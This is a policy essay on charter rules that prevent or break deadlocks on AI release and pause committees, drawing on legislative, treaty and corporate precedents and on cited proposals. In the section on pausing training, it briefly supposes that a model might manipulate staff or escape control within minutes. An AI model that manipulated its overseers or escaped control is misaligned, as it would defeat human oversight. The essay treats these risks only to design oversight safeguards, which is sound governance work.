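Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued in 2026 that governments should agree on texts before an AI crisis. A crisis can break a deadlock by making the default outcome look much worse, but it leaves little time for drafting. For example, only five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. They could move that quickly partly because experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written guidelines on both subjects.

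Early drafting may also make compromise easier, because governments do not yet know whether they will need help or have to admit to an accident. But a text written in advance may not fit the crisis that happens, and governments that see no urgent danger may leave it unfinished. Governments would also have to agree beforehand on who can declare an emergency. If declaring one required consensus, the country where the accident happened could block it.

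## Rules that end or prevent a deadlock

A charter can settle in advance what happens when members can't agree. Legislatures, treaties and company law have used most such rules for decades. There is much less evidence on AI, and this section draws on two proposals and one computer simulation.

### Odd numbers and casting votes

An odd number of members prevents ties only if everyone votes, there are two options and a simple majority is enough. The US Supreme Court normally has nine members, but after Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016 it had eight for more than a year. A tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place, so the 4–4 split in *United States v. Texas* kept on hold a programme to shield some immigrants from deportation.

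A casting vote always produces a result, but it lets one person decide when the group is evenly split. The US vice-president can break a tie in the Senate either way. But by convention, the Speaker of Britain's House of Commons votes for further debate where possible, and otherwise against any change that lacks a majority. In April 2019 the Commons tied 310–310 on whether to hold another round of votes on Brexit options, and the Speaker voted no because the proposal had no majority.

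A release committee could copy the British approach by requiring its chair to break ties in favour of whichever option is easier to undo. Without such a limit, whoever appoints the chair also has indirect control over tied votes.

### Deadlines and silence

A deadline ends a deadlock only if the charter also specifies what happens when the deadline passes. Under the US Constitution, a bill that the president neither signs nor vetoes within ten days, not counting Sundays, becomes law if Congress is in session and dies if Congress has adjourned.

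In EU merger control, a merger counts as approved if the European Commission misses its deadline. This pushes the Commission to act, but it could also reward companies that send information late, so the Commission can pause the deadline while it waits. If an AI company could release a model whenever the regulator missed its deadline, the company would have the same reason to delay handing over test results.

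Making the default outcome unpleasant for everyone doesn't guarantee agreement. In 2011 the US Congress gave a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans until late November to agree on ways to cut the deficit. If it failed, about $1.2 trillion of automatic cuts would follow, split between military and domestic spending so that both parties would dislike them. The committee reached no agreement, and the cuts began in March 2013.

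Under a silence procedure, the chair circulates a text that takes effect unless a member objects by a deadline. The UN General Assembly adopted this method in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped it from meeting, and gave members at least 72 hours to object. It passed a resolution on solidarity against Covid-19 this way, while objections blocked a rival Russian draft. Every member still has a veto, but even a member with mild doubts must actively object to use it.

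A chair can abuse a rule that treats silence as consent by sending a long document just before a holiday. The rule may suit minor model updates, but it is a poor way to approve a major release because a member who never opened the safety report counts as agreeing.

### A vote after consensus fails

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its parties speed up cuts to chemicals it already controls. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change binds all parties, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

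The parties have adopted every such adjustment by consensus and have never used the vote. The voting rule may explain this, because a country that knows the others can outvote it has a reason to bargain. But substitutes for the chemicals also became available, and a fund helped developing countries pay for them, so the voting rule can't be the only cause.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar fallback. If consensus fails, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority can decide. In June 2018 members used this rule to let the convention's inspectorate identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, voting 82–24 over Russia's opposition. Russia stayed in the convention but has rejected the investigators' findings.

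A fallback threshold can also remove the reason to compromise. Electing a pope required two-thirds of the cardinals' votes, but in 1996 Pope John Paul II allowed a simple majority to lower the threshold to a simple majority after about 33 ballots. Any group with just over half the votes could then win by waiting. Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds requirement in 2007, before any election had reached that stage. On the seven-member committee, lowering the threshold from five votes to four after two weeks would give the managers and the investor the same reason to wait.

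### Higher bodies and court-appointed custodians

A body can also end a deadlock by referring the question to someone else. Several American departments review applications to export sensitive goods. If they disagree, the chair of a joint committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board of cabinet members and finally to the president. A 1995 executive order gives the whole process 90 days. No department can block a licence forever, but each can make its objection hard to ignore. Lower bodies may stop deciding, however, as EU governments do when they abstain on pesticides and leave the choice to the Commission.

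Moving a question to another committee can also remove a veto holder. In February 2003 France, Belgium and Germany blocked NATO from planning Turkey's defence in case of a war in Iraq. The allies took the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where Belgium and Germany still had a veto but France had no seat, and agreed within a week. A chief executive who can choose which committee hears a dispute has a similar power.

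A court may be the last resort for a deadlocked company. Under section 226 of Delaware's corporation law, a judge can appoint a custodian when shareholders are too divided to elect new directors, or when a divided board threatens the business with irreparable injury and the shareholders can't end the division. The custodian normally keeps the business running, but the court can give the custodian broader powers.

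In 2015 a Delaware court ordered a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders, Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting, had stopped cooperating. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017, and Shawe bought out Elting the next year. The threat of a sale can push both sides to settle, but it also favours whichever side can afford to buy.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses are Delaware corporations, so a court could in principle appoint a custodian if their boards deadlocked. A split over one model would probably not justify an appointment, because it seldom threatens the whole business. Even if a court did appoint a custodian, that person's job would be to protect the company, not to judge whether its model is safe.

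### Easy to pause, hard to restart

Some rules make it easier to stop something than to start it again. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies this idea to a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The paper takes no position on whether such a project should exist.

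| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Stop a training run immediately | Any member of the technical staff, or the president |
| Extend the stop | Increasingly senior people, and finally the board |
| Change reporting rules or approve a new test | A simple majority of the board |
| Resume training after a pause | A supermajority of the board |
| Start training a model or begin using it inside the project | A supermajority of the board |

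A worried employee would contact a duty officer, who would carry out the stop. The officer would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have an hour to send a written justification to the teams that monitor compliance and risk. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board within several more hours.

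Hastings-Woodhouse compares the proposal to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. Airlines also train junior crew to challenge their captains. These examples support letting junior staff raise an alarm, but a stopped car line is cheap to restart and the fault is usually visible. The proposal draws on interviews with experts, and nobody has tested it.

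Under the proposal, a charter also has to choose whether a pause continues or lapses by default when the board splits. Suppose the board has seven members and needs five votes to resume training. If a pause continues until the board ends it, one employee and three board members can stop training indefinitely. If a pause lapses unless the board extends it, the same three members can't prevent a restart.

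The main objection to making pauses easy to trigger is that people will use them strategically. An employee could pause a project to sabotage it, or a committee member could delay a launch to win an unrelated argument. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that this could happen. One alternative is to let staff request a pause but not impose one, and to require another team to review each request quickly. But that would be too slow if a model could escape control within minutes, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers speculative but does not rule out.

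Employees may also stop training by honest mistake. If 200 employees each raise a false alarm once every 1,000 weeks, the project will have about ten false alarms a year. It will lose about ten hours of training a year if each alarm stops training for an hour, but about 20 weeks if each stops it for two weeks. This is a good reason to let one person start a pause but not prolong it.

American courts already combine several limits on quick stops. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but must state in writing why waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order expires within 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for a similar period for good cause, or for longer if the other side agrees. Whoever requests the order must normally put up money in case it proves wrong, which would deter most employees from reporting a danger.

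On a release committee, a limit on repeat pauses has to apply to each model as well as to each member. Otherwise, three allies who can each pause a release for 72 hours could take turns and delay it for nine days. The limit also needs an exception for new evidence, and someone other than the person requesting the pause should decide whether the evidence is new.

A power to delay a decision can matter even if the delay is temporary. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the Commons can pass them alone. A year is long enough for an election to be held or for people to change their minds. A 72-hour pause on a model gives members much less time, so it helps only if they can quickly find evidence that persuades others.

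### Retesting the disputed facts

Some deadlocks are about checkable facts. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) studies organisations that use the same published rule, for example on which electronic parts are safe in spacecraft. Each organisation has private test records showing where the rule is wrong, and they want to correct a shared model without revealing those records.

A pilot simulation with three parties tried several ways to approve a correction, and each had faults:

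- Under majority rule, two parties passed a change that harmed the third. Parties with opposite corrections could also each win in turn, so the model switched back and forth.
- Under unanimity, the parties accepted a change in an area that one of them had not tested. It broke as many cases as it fixed.
- When the records contained errors, a mistaken party vetoed the right correction in 32 of 200 randomly generated trials.
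- A veto could reveal secrets. By making nine proposals and watching how another party voted, one party estimated that party's private limit as 37, when the true figure was 38.

O'Hare then let a veto stand only if a test laboratory remeasured the disputed cases and confirmed the problem. This resolved the conflicts, and the parties had to disclose only 1 to 13 records. However, the simulation gave the laboratory the true answers, so success was built in. The parties were also programs with invented data, not people with careers or investments at stake. O'Hare directs a company that may sell services based on the work, and the code is private.

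The result shows little about how well real laboratories would settle disputes, but the earlier example of seven reviewers gives a rough idea of how accurate they would have to be. Each reviewer objects to 10% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones. Suppose a single objection triggers a new test, and the company holds the model back only if the laboratory confirms the objection.

| Rule | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models stopped |
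|---|---|---|
| One objection | 52% | 97% |
| Two objections | 15% | 84% |
| One objection, confirmed by a laboratory that is right 90% of the time | 5% | 87% |
| One objection, confirmed by a laboratory that is right 80% of the time | 10% | 78% |

The more accurate laboratory stops fewer safe models and misses fewer dangerous ones than a two-objection rule. The less accurate laboratory also stops fewer safe models than the rule, but it misses more dangerous ones. The calculation assumes that the laboratory's mistakes are independent of the reviewers', which would be false if they used the same flawed test.

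New measurements also can't settle a dispute about values. A laboratory can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but not how much of that risk is worth taking for a useful product. The company shouldn't choose the laboratory after the dispute begins, because it could pick one known for lenient tests.

O'Hare ultimately rejects voting and proposes that a neutral body check each correction against examples that no party chose. The body would limit how many corrections a party could submit, because repeated attempts could reveal the examples. O'Hare says that no such set of examples exists yet.

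### The case for binding vetoes

To make some refusals harder to overcome, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose committees with a binding veto over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over its publication. They argue that AI researchers write ethics statements about military uses of their work but have no authority to prevent those uses, and that institutions that refuse military money lose out to less cautious competitors.

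Sahoo and colleagues base their case on three precedents. The nuclear one is the weakest evidence for a veto. International inspectors can report that a country has broken the rules, but they can't punish it. The UN Security Council can, but any of its five permanent members can veto the punishment to protect an ally. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this but still credit the system with holding the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, when some forecasts expected 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. But alliances and the cost of building a bomb also discouraged countries from acquiring one.

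Ethics review of medical research is a closer match. The United States strengthened it after the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Researchers can't begin most federally funded studies on people without a review board's approval. Managers at the researchers' institution can reject a study the board has approved, but they can't approve one it has rejected. An AI company could copy this rule. But review boards mainly protect the people taking part in a study, and have no say over how others later use the results.

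Those boards also decide by majority vote, so no single member has a veto. In export controls, the third precedent, no single department has a veto either. A company needs a government licence to export certain goods and can face fines or prison for breaking the rules, but a department that opposes a licence can lose on appeal. The ethics and export examples support giving the power to refuse to a body as a whole rather than to each of its members.

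The sample charter from Sahoo and colleagues follows the same pattern. Five of eight members must vote for a veto, in writing and within 30 days, so a 4–4 split would let the transfer go ahead. Researchers can appeal, and the committee reviews each veto every year. The two community representatives would need three other votes to stop a transfer, which fits poorly with the paper's argument that affected communities should hold veto power themselves.

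Critics could say that such committees would suppress or slow legitimate research. Sahoo and colleagues reply that narrow criteria, public reasons and appeals would limit abuse, and that 30 to 60 days is short for a project lasting years. The point about time is weaker for AI releases, since OpenAI announced its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra only 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Their mathematical model doesn't help settle the matter, because it assumes every veto is fully enforced. Sahoo and colleagues call for studies of real veto decisions.

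### A full rule for the seven-member committee

For the release committee of three managers, two experts, an investor and a public representative, a charter could combine several of these devices:

1. A model stays unreleased until the committee approves it.
2. Every threshold counts all seven seats, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against the motion. The chair has no casting vote.
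3. A full release needs five votes. One trial per model, with at most 1,000 users and lasting 30 days, needs four.
4. If a motion for full release gets three or four votes, an independent laboratory retests the facts in dispute within ten days. At least five members must have chosen the laboratory in advance. The committee votes again by day 14. No trial can begin before the laboratory reports, and if it confirms a serious danger, a trial also needs five votes.
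5. Any member can pause a test, trial or release for 72 hours by giving written reasons. Two members can extend the pause to 14 days. Each model can have only one such pause unless the laboratory agrees that there is new evidence.
6. A longer halt needs four votes, and restarting after it needs five.
7. Five members make a quorum. If too few attend, the committee meets again three days later with a quorum of four. Any pause continues until then.
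8. Each member has an alternate from the same group, named in advance.

Suppose the committee splits 4–3 as before, with the experts and the public representative against release because they think the model could help a novice break into a hospital's computers. The motion fails by one vote, and the laboratory tests the claim. If the tests confirm the danger, the model stays unreleased while the company works on safeguards. If they don't, one opponent may change sides, which would allow a full release. If nobody does, the four supporters can approve only the trial.

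The trial is a concession to the company, and it carries some risk because one user out of 1,000 could do serious harm. It also gives the company a reason to cooperate with the laboratory, since no trial can start without a report.

If one expert is ill and has no alternate available, the vote is 4–2. Two-thirds of those present support release, but the motion fails because it needs five votes. If the investor is missing instead, the vote is 3–3. The laboratory still does its test, and the investor has up to two weeks to return or send an alternate. If the investor does neither, the managers can't get even a trial.

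If the three opponents and their alternates refuse to attend the vote on the trial, the four supporters are one short of a quorum. Three days later, the four are enough for a quorum and can approve the trial if the laboratory hasn't confirmed the danger. The boycott delays the decision by three days, but the opponents lose the chance to argue their case.

The managers might also stay away to stop the committee from halting a model already on sale. The two experts can keep it paused for 14 days without a meeting. At the second meeting, the experts, the investor and the public representative make a quorum, but a longer halt needs all four of their votes. If the investor refuses, the pause expires and the model goes back on sale, just as it would have if the managers had come and voted no.
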